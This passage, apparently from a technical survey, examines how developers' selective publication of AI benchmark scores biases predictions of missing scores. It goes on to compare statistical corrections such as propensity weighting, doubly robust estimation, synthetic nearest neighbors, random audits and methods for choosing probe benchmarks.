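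This result eases the concern that developers tune their models to popular benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about whether they withhold low scores. With only 19 benchmarks, the analysis could easily miss a modest effect. Epoch AI also ran three of the nine reported benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, so developers could not have withheld low scores on those. Some withholding is plausible given the incentives and the Chatbot Arena case, but nobody has measured how common it is across ordinary benchmarks.

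### How large the bias can be

Suppose the best possible prediction of a model's score on a benchmark, given all its known scores, is t. The actual score is t + d, where d follows a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer runs the test but publishes the score only if d is positive.

The average of the positive half of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the center. Published scores therefore lie on average 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 points above the correct prediction, and withheld scores lie 4.0 points below it. A predictor trained on the published scores predicts t + 4.0, so on average it overstates withheld scores by 8.0 points and the scores of untested models by 4.0.

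More data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. Published deviations have a standard deviation of about 3.0 points, so the standard error of their average falls from 0.7 with 20 deviations to 0.07 with 2,000, but the average is still centered on the wrong value.

Shrinkage doesn't help either, because it pulls predictions toward an average that is too high. Suppose t = 60 + x, where x summarizes the model's known scores and averages zero. Training on the published scores gives 64 + x, and shrinking the slope by a factor c gives 64 + cx. The next table shows how far these predictions overstate the withheld scores of a strong model with x = 10 and a weak one with x = −10.

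| c | Strong model | Weak model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shrinkage) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 0 (always predict the average) | −2 | 18 | 8 |

Shrinkage moves the error from one model to another, but the average stays at 8 points.

Running more questions removes only part of the bias. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related bias from ranking models by noisy scores, where the top models are partly the luckiest. That bias shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks, because longer tests have less noise. In our example, the 5-point spread in scores could combine a 3-point spread from noise with a 4-point spread from real differences between models (3² + 4² = 5²). An endless test would remove the noise, but the developer could still withhold scores that were low for real reasons. The predictor would then overstate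 the withheld scores by 2 × 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 points.

Real developers are unlikely to follow such a strict rule. The next table gives the bias, in points, for weaker versions of it.

| Share published if above t | Share published if below t | Overstatement for untested models | Overstatement for withheld scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.2 | 1.6 |
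| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out 30% of scores, mostly low ones, creates a bias of several points (second row), while leaving out the same share at random does no harm (last row).

A developer may also compare its score with a competitor's rather than with a statistical prediction. If the competitor scored 70 and the developer publishes only higher scores, weaker models' scores are more likely to go unpublished because those models need more luck to exceed 70.

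| Correct prediction | Average published score | Average withheld score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 72.6 | 63.6 | 9.1 |
| 70 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 8.0 |
| 75 | 76.4 | 67.4 | 9.1 |

The correct predictions span ten points, but the published averages span less than four, so this rule distorts the slope as well as the level. It makes the benchmark look less closely related to other tests than it is.

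### When a gap is harmless

Now suppose the developer runs the test only if the model's known scores are above average, so x is positive, and always publishes the result. If x has a standard deviation of about 14 points, the published scores average 71.3 and the missing ones would average 48.7. This gap of more than 22 points looks much worse than the 8-point gap in the first example.

But a regression on the known scores is unbiased here. Models with the same x were either all tested or all untested, and the deviation d did not affect which. The fitted line is therefore 60 + x, as it would be with complete data. As in the earlier web-task example, the column's average would still be a poor prediction for untested models, and the regression's predictions for them depend on the relation staying linear where there are no scores.

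The other condition is that the predictor uses the scores on which the decision was based. Suppose the developer first runs a quick internal test whose result has a correlation of 0.6 with d. It runs the full benchmark only when the internal result is good, and publishes every score it gets from the full benchmark. The published scores are 0.6 × 4.0 = 2.4 points too high on average, and a predictor trained on them overstates the missing scores by 4.8 points. This bias arises even though the developer never saw the missing scores. Adding the internal result to the table would remove it.

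Scores that are missing at random (MAR) in a full public table may be missing not at random (MNAR) when an analyst uses only part of it. This can happen if developers decide which scores to report based on a model's coding score, and the analyst uses five probe benchmarks that don't include coding.

### Why the table cannot reveal the problem

The usual check on hidden scores does not detect the bias in the first example, where the developer publishes only positive deviations. The hidden scores went through the same selection as the training scores, so predictions of t + 4.0 fit them well. The next table gives the root mean squared error, in points, of this biased predictor and the correct one.

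| Prediction | Error on hidden published scores | Error on withheld scores |
|---|---|---|
| t + 4.0, learned from published scores | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| t, correct over all models | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The check would favor the wrong predictor. Testing on later models or unseen model families doesn't solve this if developers also chose which of those scores to publish. *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (Ma and Chen, 2019) states that the average squared error on observed cells is an unbiased estimate of the error over the whole table if every cell has the same chance of being observed. When the chances differ, the estimate may be biased. Recommender systems have the same problem because users mostly rate things they like, which makes predictions for everything else too optimistic.

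Could a statistical test on the table at least warn us? For models with the same known scores x, the distribution of the target score y is a mixture of two parts:

P(y | x) = P(observed | x) × P(y | x, observed) + P(missing | x) × P(y | x, missing).

A large enough table determines every term except the last, P(y | x, missing). MAR is the assumption that this distribution equals P(y | x, observed). The table contains no scores from the missing group, so it is compatible with any distribution of those scores.

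For example, suppose 20 models have the same known scores, and the ten with a published web-task score average 64 on it. If scores are MAR, the other ten should also average about 64. If developers withheld low scores, the other ten might average 56, but the table of published scores would look the same.

This is what Bertsimas and colleagues mean when they call the mechanism an unverifiable property of the data. Testing it requires an extra assumption. For example, if we knew that deviations follow a bell curve, we would be suspicious of a column in which they stop abruptly at a lower limit. But a benchmark with naturally lopsided scores could look the same.

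An analyst can find evidence against MCAR by comparing models that have a web-task score with those that don't. If the first group also does better in coding, the gaps are not completely random. Passing this check proves little, however. In the first example, publication depends only on d, which is unrelated to the known scores, so the two groups would look alike on every other benchmark. Predictions of the withheld scores would still be 8 points too high. Detecting this bias requires information from outside the table, such as an independent run of the missing tests or a record of how the developer chose what to publish.

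### Correlations estimated on strong models

Even harmless gaps can distort the correlations that many predictors use. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one correlate at 0.8 over all models, but only strong models have taken the new one. Statisticians call this range restriction. The strong models differ less on the old benchmark, so differences in their new scores depend more on everything else. If selection cuts the variance of the old scores to a fraction k of its full value, a correlation r becomes

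r√k / √(1 − r² + r²k).

| Models with a score on the new benchmark | k | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.80 |
| The stronger half on the old benchmark | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| The strongest tenth | 0.17 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.48 is an accurate measure of how well the old scores separate the strongest models from each other. Errors arise when a predictor combines it with figures from a different group.

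Suppose two benchmarks would each have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 if every model took them, but only the half with the higher old scores has taken the new one. The new benchmark's observed scores then have a mean of 59.6 and a standard deviation of 11.5. A pairwise predictor might combine these figures with the old benchmark's mean and standard deviation over all models and the correlation of 0.63 among models with both scores. It would then predict a new score of 52 instead of 38 for a model with an old score of 35, and 81 instead of 86 for a model with an old score of 95. An ordinary regression on the models with both scores avoids this error, because selecting models by their old scores doesn't change the slope in score points. EM can also recover the correlation of 0.8 across all models, since these gaps are MAR.

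Withholding scores that fall below the prediction instead raises the correlation, which makes the benchmark look more predictable than it is. In the first example, if x has a standard deviation of about 14 points, the correlation between known scores and the target is 0.94 over all models. Among the published scores it is 0.98, because the scores below the prediction are missing. A real benchmark may have both kinds of gap, so it can be hard to guess even whether the published correlation is too high or too low.

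### What a gap can reveal

We always know which scores are missing, even when most of them are, and the pattern of missing scores can contain useful information. Ma and Chen found that groups of users rate the same groups of items in two recommendation data sets, so the observed ratings form blocks. Score matrices should have blocks as well, because leaderboards run fixed suites of benchmarks and developers in the same period report similar benchmarks.

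Missing scores can help identify what kind of model a row describes. A model with a score on Humanity's Last Exam but none on MMLU is probably recent, since developers have been replacing old tests with harder ones. If such models do better on coding than expected from their other scores, a regression can capture this with an indicator for a missing MMLU score, as long as enough models without an MMLU score have a coding score.

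No predictor can learn from the table what an empty MMLU cell implies about the missing score. Every training example for that column has an MMLU score, so the indicator for a missing MMLU score never varies. The adaptive regressions of Bertsimas and colleagues have the same limit, because they also need training examples that include the target.

A missing target score can therefore suggest either a high or a low result, and deciding which requires outside knowledge. GPT-5.6's missing MMLU score is probably high, because models of that class score close to the benchmark's ceiling. A missing web-task score is more suspicious when the announcement lists every other agent benchmark. If developers publish 90% of the scores that beat the prediction and 50% of the rest, and every missing score was measured, 83% of the missing ones are below the prediction. These interpretations can also become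 outdated. Before February 2026, a missing SWE-bench Verified score for a new OpenAI coding model might have been a bad sign, but since then omitting it has been company policy.

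## Correcting for scores that are missing for a reason

If we know how likely different models' scores were to be published, we can correct an average or train a better predictor. The standard correction gives more weight to the kinds of scores that are rarely published.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

Suppose 100 strong models would average 80 on a benchmark and 100 weak models would average 50, so the true average is 65. Each strong model's score appears in the table with probability 0.8, and each weak model's with probability 0.2. The table then has about 80 scores from strong models and 20 from weak ones, and their average is about 74.

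Inverse-propensity weighting divides each reported score by its propensity, the probability of observing it. A strong score counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and a weak score counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The weighted total is 80 × 1.25 × 80 + 20 × 5 × 50 = 13,000, and dividing by the 200 models gives an average of 65.

The correction makes the average noisier because each weak score now stands for five models. The 100 reported scores are only as informative as 64 equally weighted ones, by the earlier formula for effective sample size.

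Weighting cannot correct the average if weak models' scores are never reported, because their propensity is zero and there are no scores to weight. The average of the reported scores would be 80 whether the weak models would have scored 50 or 10.

The method also depends on correct propensities. If we wrongly believe that weak models report with probability 0.4, their scores count only 2.5 times and the weighted total falls to 10,500. Dividing by 200 gives 52.5, which is worse than no correction. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 150, instead gives 70. This version, called self-normalized weighting, is slightly biased but usually more stable.

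Even with correct group propensities, the weighted average is biased if reporting depends on the score within a group. If weak models report mainly when they do unusually well, their 20 reported scores might average 60, and the weighted average would be 70.

### Weighting a whole matrix

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this idea to recommender systems, giving every cell of the matrix its own propensity. They first used it to estimate a predictor's error. They divided the error on each observed cell by that cell's propensity, added up the results, and divided the total by the number of cells in the whole matrix.

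To test it, they built a complete table of film ratings and revealed 5% of the cells, making high ratings much more likely to appear than low ones. They then compared several deliberately flawed predictors, including these two. The errors are mean absolute errors in stars.

| Flaw in the predictor | True error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives five stars to some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
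| Gives five stars to some four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted check ranks the worse predictor higher because the one-star ratings that would reveal its errors are rarely observed. The weighted check estimates both predictors' errors correctly, but it uses the true propensities (each rating's probability of being observed).

The same weights can go into training. Schnabel and colleagues fit offsets and hidden factors much as BenchPress does, but divide each cell's squared error by its propensity. Ordinary factorization is the special case in which all propensities are equal.

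In practice, someone has to estimate the propensities. One way uses Bayes' rule:

P(observed | score) = P(score | observed) × P(observed) / P(score).

The last term is the share of all cells, including empty ones, that would have this score, so estimating it requires a small random sample of measurements. Suppose 23.3% of cells are filled, 30% of published scores are above 80, and 15% of randomly chosen cells score above 80 when measured. The propensity of a score above 80 is then 0.30 × 0.233/0.15, or about 47%, compared with 19% for lower scores. A logistic regression on recorded features, such as a user's age group or an item's type, can also estimate propensities. It needs no random sample, but it assumes that these features account for all of the selection.

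Schnabel and colleagues tested both on ratings of randomly chosen items, which is the right test because the users did not select those items.

| Data | Propensity estimate | Squared error, unweighted | Squared error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo songs | Bayes' rule | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats in a simulated shop | Logistic regression | 1.202 | 1.093 |

The large gain came where they had a random sample, of about 2,700 song ratings, to estimate the propensities.

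### Estimating propensities from the gaps

Ma and Chen estimate each cell's propensity, its probability of being observed, without features or a random sample. They make a second table with a 1 for each observed cell and a 0 for each empty one. They model each propensity as the logistic function of a hidden number and assume that the table of hidden numbers has a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which is a looser assumption than low rank. They fit the hidden numbers to the 1s and 0s by maximum likelihood, then use the resulting propensities to weight the observed scores.

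They tried the weights with six completion methods on the coat data, again testing on randomly chosen items.

| Method | Squared error, unweighted | Squared error, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic matrix factorization | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| SVD | 1.203 | 1.202 |
| SVD++ | 1.208 | 1.248 |
| Soft-Impute | 1.064 | 0.998 |
| Max-norm | 1.168 | 1.471 |
| Weighted trace norm | 1.396 | 1.396 |

Only Soft-Impute clearly improved, and max-norm got much worse. Choosing a good method mattered more than weighting it. The unweighted factorization in the first row beats the weighted one that Schnabel and colleagues reported for the same data, and adding logistic-regression weights to the first-row factorization raised its error to 1.025.

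On the MovieLens film ratings, weighting lowered the error of four of the six methods. But the test used held-out ratings of films that users had chosen to rate, so it does not show whether predictions improved for films they had not rated.

### Whether benchmark scores meet the assumptions

A low-rank pattern of gaps is plausible for a score matrix, since leaderboards and developers fill it in blocks. The other assumptions are harder to accept. Ma and Chen require every propensity to be positive, but a text-only model can never have a score on an image benchmark. They also assume that each cell appears independently of the others, whereas developers often report a suite of tests together. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos sort their matrix by coverage, the corner with the least-tested models and benchmarks is almost empty. They acknowledge that this uneven coverage violates the usual assumption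 of uniform sampling, but do not correct for it because they want only a rough estimate of each score.

The matrix is also too small for the theory to offer a useful guarantee. Ma and Chen bound the average squared error of the estimated propensities by 4eτ(1/√m + 1/√n), where m and n are the matrix's dimensions and τ limits the nuclear norm. Even if every BenchPress cell had the same 23.3% chance of being filled, τ would have to be about 1.2. The bound would then be about 2.5, which is uninformative because the squared error between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

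Propensities estimated from the gaps can correct for selection by type of model or benchmark, but not for selection on the individual result, even with a larger matrix. If a developer publishes only scores that beat the best possible prediction, as in the earlier example, the gaps look like coin flips. The estimated propensity is then 0.5 everywhere, so all the weights are equal and the 8-point bias for withheld scores remains.

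### Doubly robust estimation

Augmented inverse-propensity weighting starts with a prediction m for every cell. Where a score y was observed, it adds the prediction's error, y − m, divided by the estimated propensity q. The estimate is the average of the resulting values over all cells.

In the example with strong and weak models, suppose a poor predictor gives every model 74. The 80 measured scores for strong models average 6 points above that, and the 20 for weak models average 24 points below it. With the correct propensities, the corrections add up to 80 × 6 × 1.25 − 20 × 24 × 5 = −1,800. Dividing by all 200 models gives −9, so the corrected average is 74 − 9 = 65.

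| Predictions (strong, weak) | Propensities (strong, weak) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 74, 74 (wrong) | 0.8, 0.2 (right) | 65 |
| 80, 50 (right) | 0.5, 0.5 (wrong) | 65 |
| 74, 74 (wrong) | 0.5, 0.5 (wrong) | 74 |

Either model may be wrong, but not both, and this is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. For a cell with expected score t and true propensity p, the expected estimate is m + p(t − m)/q. Subtracting t leaves a bias of

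(t − m)(p/q − 1),

which is the predictor's error multiplied by the relative error in the propensity. If the prediction is 5 points too low and the true propensity is 20% above the estimated one, the bias is only 1 point.

The derivation assumes that, among cells with the same t and p, publication doesn't depend on the score. If a developer withholds disappointing results, a predictor fitted to the published scores overestimates the withheld ones, but its errors on the published scores average zero, so the correction is also zero. The estimator also targets an average, such as a benchmark's mean or a predictor's error rate, which can be correct even when the errors for individual models are large.

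*N²-Bench* (Chin, Khubchandani et al., 2025) includes a method for predicting individual missing scores that is doubly robust in another sense. It needs either a similar model or a similar benchmark. Suppose a neighboring model scored 70 on web tasks and 78 on coding, and the target model scored 85 on coding. The predicted web-task score is 70 + 85 − 78 = 77. If every score is the product of one hidden number for the model and one for the benchmark, the size of the error is the difference between the two models' numbers times the difference between the two benchmarks' numbers, so the error is small if either pair is closely matched.

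### Synthetic nearest neighbors

*Causal Matrix Completion* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that every cell have some chance of being observed. It treats each cell as a potential outcome, the score that a model would get if someone ran the test. Its method, synthetic nearest neighbors, fills an empty cell using "anchor" models that have taken the target benchmark and "anchor" benchmarks that the target model has taken. Every anchor model must also have a score on every anchor benchmark.

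| | Maths | Science | Coding | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Model Q | 60 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Target model | 75 | 65 | 65 | ? |

The method first removes noise from the block by keeping only its largest singular values. It then fits weights on P and Q to the target's known scores. Here 0.75 × P + 0.25 × Q matches all three. Applying the same weights to web tasks gives 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50. The calculation uses no propensities, so it doesn't matter whether the target could ever have had a web-task score. The weights can also be negative or add up to more than one, so the prediction, unlike an average of neighbors, can exceed every anchor model's score.

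*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version of the estimator and the conditions under which it works. Scores must come from a low-rank model plus noise. The target model's hidden factors must be a combination of the anchor models' factors, and likewise for the benchmarks. Which scores are missing may depend in any way on the hidden factors and on which other scores are missing, but the noise must average to zero whatever the pattern of missing scores. Agarwal and colleagues call this last assumption fundamentally untestable.

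These conditions hold when a developer skips web tasks because its model is weak at agent work in general, provided that the anchor benchmarks also measure agent work. They fail when a developer hides a single surprising result. If the result was surprising because of noise, the noise in the published scores no longer averages to zero. If it reflected an ability that no anchor benchmark measures, the target benchmark's factors are not a combination of the anchors' factors.

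The evidence comes mostly from simulations. In the 2021 paper, Agarwal and colleagues simulated ratings with three kinds of gaps. Their method recovered the true distribution of ratings in all three cases. A version of Soft-Impute with propensity weights did so only when the gaps were completely random. Across their experiments, methods with these weights performed about as well as the same methods without them.

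The 2026 paper adds confidence intervals. In simulated tables from 25 × 25 to 500 × 500, the nominal 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. But only one cell was missing from each table, and the researchers gave the method the correct rank.

A score matrix that is 77% empty has far smaller complete blocks. An average BenchPress benchmark has scores for about 20 models. If scores were scattered at random, the expected number of those models with scores on five other given benchmarks would be about 0.01. Real coverage is more clustered, and the matrix contains complete blocks of 42 models by 4 benchmarks and 7 by 10. But these blocks involve popular tests, for which predictions are least needed. Small blocks also reduce accuracy. For a square block, the slower-shrinking part of the error bound from Agarwal and colleagues falls with the fourth root of the block's side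 length, so halving that part requires a block about 16 times as long and 16 times as wide.

### Simulated gaps in answers to individual questions

Simulations can also show how an evaluation method behaves when the reason for the gaps is known. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* does this for item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers. The default simulation has 1,000 models and 1,000 questions, and the researchers repeated each setting 50 times with three kinds of gaps:

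- **MCAR:** they hid up to 80% of the answers at random.
- **MAR:** they made gaps more likely for models and questions further down the table.
- **MNAR:** they picked some questions at random and hid every wrong answer to them.

When answers were missing completely at random (MCAR), accuracy fell as more went missing, and most methods did about equally well. Results were similar when answers were missing at random (MAR). When answers were missing not at random (MNAR), the widely used package mirt failed to produce any estimates, while the study's own method, cBMM, still ranked models and questions well. The study shows these errors only in box plots, without the numbers, so the loss of accuracy is hard to compare with other work.

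The MNAR design can make accuracy look much higher than it is. On average, half of the simulated answers are correct. If the researchers hide the wrong answers to half of the questions, a quarter of all answers disappear and the visible accuracy rises from 50% to 67%. Hiding the wrong answers to 80% of the questions would raise it to 83%.

cBMM's good result is surprising because the method fits only visible answers, and every visible answer to an affected question is correct. Lowering the question's estimated difficulty therefore always improves the fit, so a sensible estimate must depend partly on where the algorithm starts and stops. An evaluator who knew the rule that determined which answers were missing could do much better by marking every missing answer to those questions as wrong.

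### Sensitivity analysis

The table can't show how developers chose which scores to publish, but we can ask how strong that selection would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a buyer wants the better coding model. Model X has a measured score of 70, and Model Y has no published score but a predicted score of 76. If the prediction is too high by δ points, Y's expected score is 76 − δ, and the buyer should choose X if δ exceeds 6.

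The publication rules from the earlier example give some reference points for judging whether a δ of 6 is plausible. The table shows Y's expected score if the developer ran the test and withheld the result, for two values of the standard deviation of scores around the best prediction.

| Share published above the prediction | Share published below it | Y's score, deviation of 5 | Y's score, deviation of 10 |
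|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| 90% | 50% | 72.2 | 68.4 |
| 90% | 80% | 74.4 | 72.9 |

With a deviation of 5, only the strictest rule changes the choice, but at 10 moderate selection is enough to change it. If both scores were predictions with the same δ, their order would never change, so it helps to set δ separately for each reason a score may be missing. This analysis covers only systematic error and does not include the usual random error.

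According to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026), classical models of data that are missing not at random (MNAR) require strong assumptions, while bounds with minimal assumptions are valid but can be very wide. For example, if 20 of 84 models have published scores that average 60, and the other 64 could score anything from 0 to 100, the average over all models lies between about 14 and 90.

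### Measuring a random sample of the missing cells

A random audit replaces the assumed δ with an estimate. The auditor lists the empty cells that someone could fill, draws some at random, runs those tests, and subtracts each measured score from its prediction. The average difference estimates the bias. If the predictions are 5 points too high on average, subtracting 5 from all of them corrects the average for the empty cells on the list.

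This is doubly robust estimation with known propensities, because the auditor sets each cell's probability of being sampled. The estimated average is therefore unbiased even if the predictor is poor and nobody knows why the scores were missing.

The number of cells needed depends on s, the standard deviation of the prediction errors, and on h, the margin of error that the auditor will accept. For 95% confidence,

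n = (1.96 × s / h)².

If BenchPress's errors on the missing cells followed a bell curve and their median size were the published 4.63 points, s would be about 7. Occasional large errors could easily raise it to 10.

| Margin of error (points) | Cells needed, s = 7 | Cells needed, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 189 | 385 |
| 2 | 48 | 97 |
| 3 | 21 | 43 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 |

The smallest samples should be a little larger, because the auditor also has to estimate s. These figures apply to all 8,568 empty BenchPress cells together. For a single benchmark with 64 empty cells, a margin of 2 points with s = 10 requires 39 measurements instead of 97, because the audit measures a large share of those cells.

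A small audit can detect strong selection. With 16 cells and s = 10, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a bias of 8 points would be statistically significant about 90% of the time. Detecting a bias of 1.6 points 80% of the time would take about 307 cells.

The auditor must not replace expensive or failed runs with easier ones, because that reintroduces selection. Differences in setup can also look like selection. If the auditor's scaffold gives lower scores than the developers' scaffolds, predictions will seem too high even when nobody withheld any scores. Rerunning a random sample of published cells in the auditor's scaffold separates the two effects. If the missing cells score 6 points below their predictions and the rerun cells score 2 points below their published scores, that leaves about 4 points to attribute to selection.

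An auditor can give cells different chances of selection, sampling cheap tests more often, and weight each result by the inverse of its known selection probability. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses known probabilities in a similar way for questions within a benchmark. It chooses the next questions partly with a factor model fitted to older models' answers. Its confidence intervals are as narrow as those from uniform sampling with up to five times as many questions.

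### Which remedies have been tested on AI benchmarks

Researchers have tested most of these corrections only on other data, or only where an evaluator controlled the gaps.

| Remedy | Tests on AI benchmark data | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Propensities estimated from features or gaps | None in the studies above | Ratings of songs, coats and films |
| Doubly robust averages | Random samples of questions within a benchmark | – |
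| Synthetic nearest neighbors | None in the studies above | Simulations, ratings and economic data |
| Item response models with MNAR gaps | None with real answers | Simulated answers |
| Network trained on MNAR gaps | Published scores only | Ratings, general data tables and economic data |
| Random audit of missing cells | None in the studies above | Random song ratings, used to estimate propensities |

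The second row refers to the work of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt. Their augmented weighting method kept a modest advantage for models stronger than those in the training data. They drew the questions at random, so they knew each question's probability of being selected (its propensity).

The network in the fifth row is MatrixFormer. According to *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, some of its artificial training tables had gaps that depended on the missing values, so it may have learned to correct for such gaps. Its benchmark results can't confirm this, because the researchers could measure its errors only on published scores.

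Chin and colleagues also include a language-model task with 15 open models, the 57 MMLU subjects and 100 prompt templates. They have the complete results and reveal each score with a set probability, so the task tests prediction from few scores but not correction for selective publication. Researchers could run a stricter test on the same data by hiding mostly low scores and checking whether a correction recovers them.

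## Choosing which benchmarks to run and when to rely on a prediction

A laboratory that tests its own new model chooses which benchmarks to skip. It can run a few probe benchmarks, predict the other scores, and run another benchmark only where the prediction is too uncertain for the decision it has to make.

### A greedy search for probes

Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose probes with a greedy search, which adds one benchmark at a time and never reconsiders an earlier choice. To test a set of probes, they take each model in turn, hide its scores on all other benchmarks, and have BenchPress predict them. They first test every benchmark as the only probe and keep the one with the lowest median error across all models. They then test each remaining benchmark alongside the first, keep the best, and continue until they have ten probes.

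They ran the search once with all benchmarks as candidates and once with only 25 cheap ones. The table lists the first five probes from each run.

| Candidates | First five probes | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| All 133 benchmarks | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (programming contests), MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU), ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 |
| 25 cheap benchmarks | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 |

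Selecting benchmarks one at a time, without reconsidering earlier choices, loses little accuracy. In a test of all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks, the best set had an error of 4.47 points.

Neither error in the table fairly estimates the error on a new model, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes using the same scores they used to measure the error. They also count each probe score as an error of zero, as they did in their test on later models. Five probes could fill up to 420 of the 2,604 cells. If they filled that many, and if the errors followed a bell curve, the median error on the hidden scores would be about 5.0 points for the first set instead of 3.93. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the sets as specific to this version of the matrix and recommend repeating the search for any other version.

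The best probes also depend on the purpose. When the goal was to rank models correctly on each benchmark, the search over all benchmarks chose GPQA Diamond, BrowseComp, Codeforces, DROP and ScreenSpot-Pro, only two of which are in the first set above. With these five, BenchPress correctly ordered 86.3% of model pairs that were at least five points apart.

### Coverage and information

Smola chooses probes from the estimated correlations between benchmarks, without making trial predictions, and compares four measures of how good a set of probes is:

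- **Explained variance** adds up, over all benchmarks, the share of variance that a regression on the probes explains.
- **Facility location** gives each benchmark credit only for its correlation with its best single proxy among the probes. The name comes from the problem of placing a few facilities so that every customer is near one.
- **Entropy** is the joint uncertainty of the probes' own scores, so it favors a benchmark that the earlier probes predict badly.
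- **Mutual information** is the amount of information that the probes' scores carry about all the other scores.

Smola calls the first two "coverage" objectives because they score a set of benchmarks by how well it predicts every benchmark. The other two come from research on where to place sensors.

A small example with seven benchmarks shows the difference. Suppose three are near-duplicate chemistry tests that correlate at 0.95 with each other. Two others correlate at 0.2 with each chemistry test and are uncorrelated with each other. The sixth is a slightly noisy average of those two, and it correlates at 0.7 with each of them and at 0.28 with each chemistry test. The seventh is an outlier that correlates with none of the others.

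Explained variance and facility location both select a chemistry test first because it can stand in for its two near-duplicates. Entropy also selects it first, but only because of a tie-breaking rule. The next table gives the value of each candidate for the second selection. For entropy, it shows the variance in each candidate that the first test leaves unexplained, which determines the choice.

| Second probe | Facility location | Explained variance | Entropy |
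|---|---|---|---|
| Another chemistry test | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| The average | **1.72** | **1.82** | 0.92 |
| One part of the average | 1.22 | 1.39 | 0.96 |
| The outlier | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |

After a chemistry test has been run, choosing the next benchmark by entropy selects the outlier, because the chemistry test predicts it worst. But the outlier doesn't help predict the other benchmarks. The chemistry test and the outlier together explain 39% of the variance of the other five benchmarks, while the chemistry test and the average explain 56%.

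Selecting benchmarks by mutual information picks the average first, because the other six benchmarks jointly explain 98% of its variance, more than for any other test. The second and third picks are both chemistry tests, and the third adds almost nothing to the second. Mutual information depends on ratios, so cutting an unexplained variance from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.5, although the latter reduces squared error 50 times as much.

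The same thing happens with real scores. On the pooled leaderboards, the first benchmark chosen by maximizing mutual information is usually Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark graded by a language model. According to the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks explain 95% of its variance. But when used alone as a probe, it predicts the others with an R² of only 0.17, compared with 0.53 for MMLU's astronomy questions.

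### Does careful selection beat random choice?

Smola compared the four objectives with random choice on held-out models. The table gives R² with five probes.

| Matrix | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
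| Pooled leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress, earlier version | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Smola made 32 such comparisons, using 11 matrices and sets of three, five or ten probes. Facility location did significantly better than random choice in 16 of them and significantly better than each information objective in 15, and it never did significantly worse than any of these. Explained variance predicts about equally well, but Smola recommends facility location, partly because a greedy search always reaches at least 63% of the best possible facility-location value.

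On the BenchPress matrix, no method was significantly better than random choice for any number of probes, because the estimated correlations are too inaccurate, as the negative R² in the earlier tests suggested. Smola also drew random sets of five probes and checked whether the sets with higher calculated explained variance gave more accurate predictions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 on the MMLU subjects and 0.01 on BenchPress.

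This seems to conflict with Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who found that random probes did clearly worse than chosen ones at every number of probes. But they tested the chosen probes on the same data they used to choose them, which gave those probes an advantage. Coverage probably matters too. The average benchmark in their matrix has scores for 23% of the models, so a model has on average only 1.2 of five random probes. A popular benchmark such as GPQA Diamond has scores for many more models, so BenchPress can use it as an input more often. A laboratory that runs all five probes itself would have five inputs whether the probes were random or chosen. For a matrix this sparse, cost and relevance are therefore better reasons for choosing a probe than its estimated correlations.

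The choice of benchmarks matters most when the budget is small. On the text-embedding tasks, R² was 0.157 higher with facility location than with random choice when one probe was used, but only 0.023 higher with five. Accounting for the number of questions in each benchmark also matters most when the budget is small. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions. With a budget of 1% of all questions, R² was 0.836 when Smola divided each subject's value by its number of questions, 0.373 when the selection ignored the number of questions, and 0.707 with random subjects.

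Probes are also chosen to predict only the benchmarks included as targets in the search, so they may not predict others well. When Smola left one type of text-embedding task out of the search, the probes predicted those tasks no better than random probes. Adding the tasks back as targets, but not as possible probes, raised R² on them from 0.668 to 0.707. A laboratory that mainly cares about agent tasks should therefore include agent benchmarks among the targets, even if they are too expensive to use as probes.

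### Running part of the target benchmark

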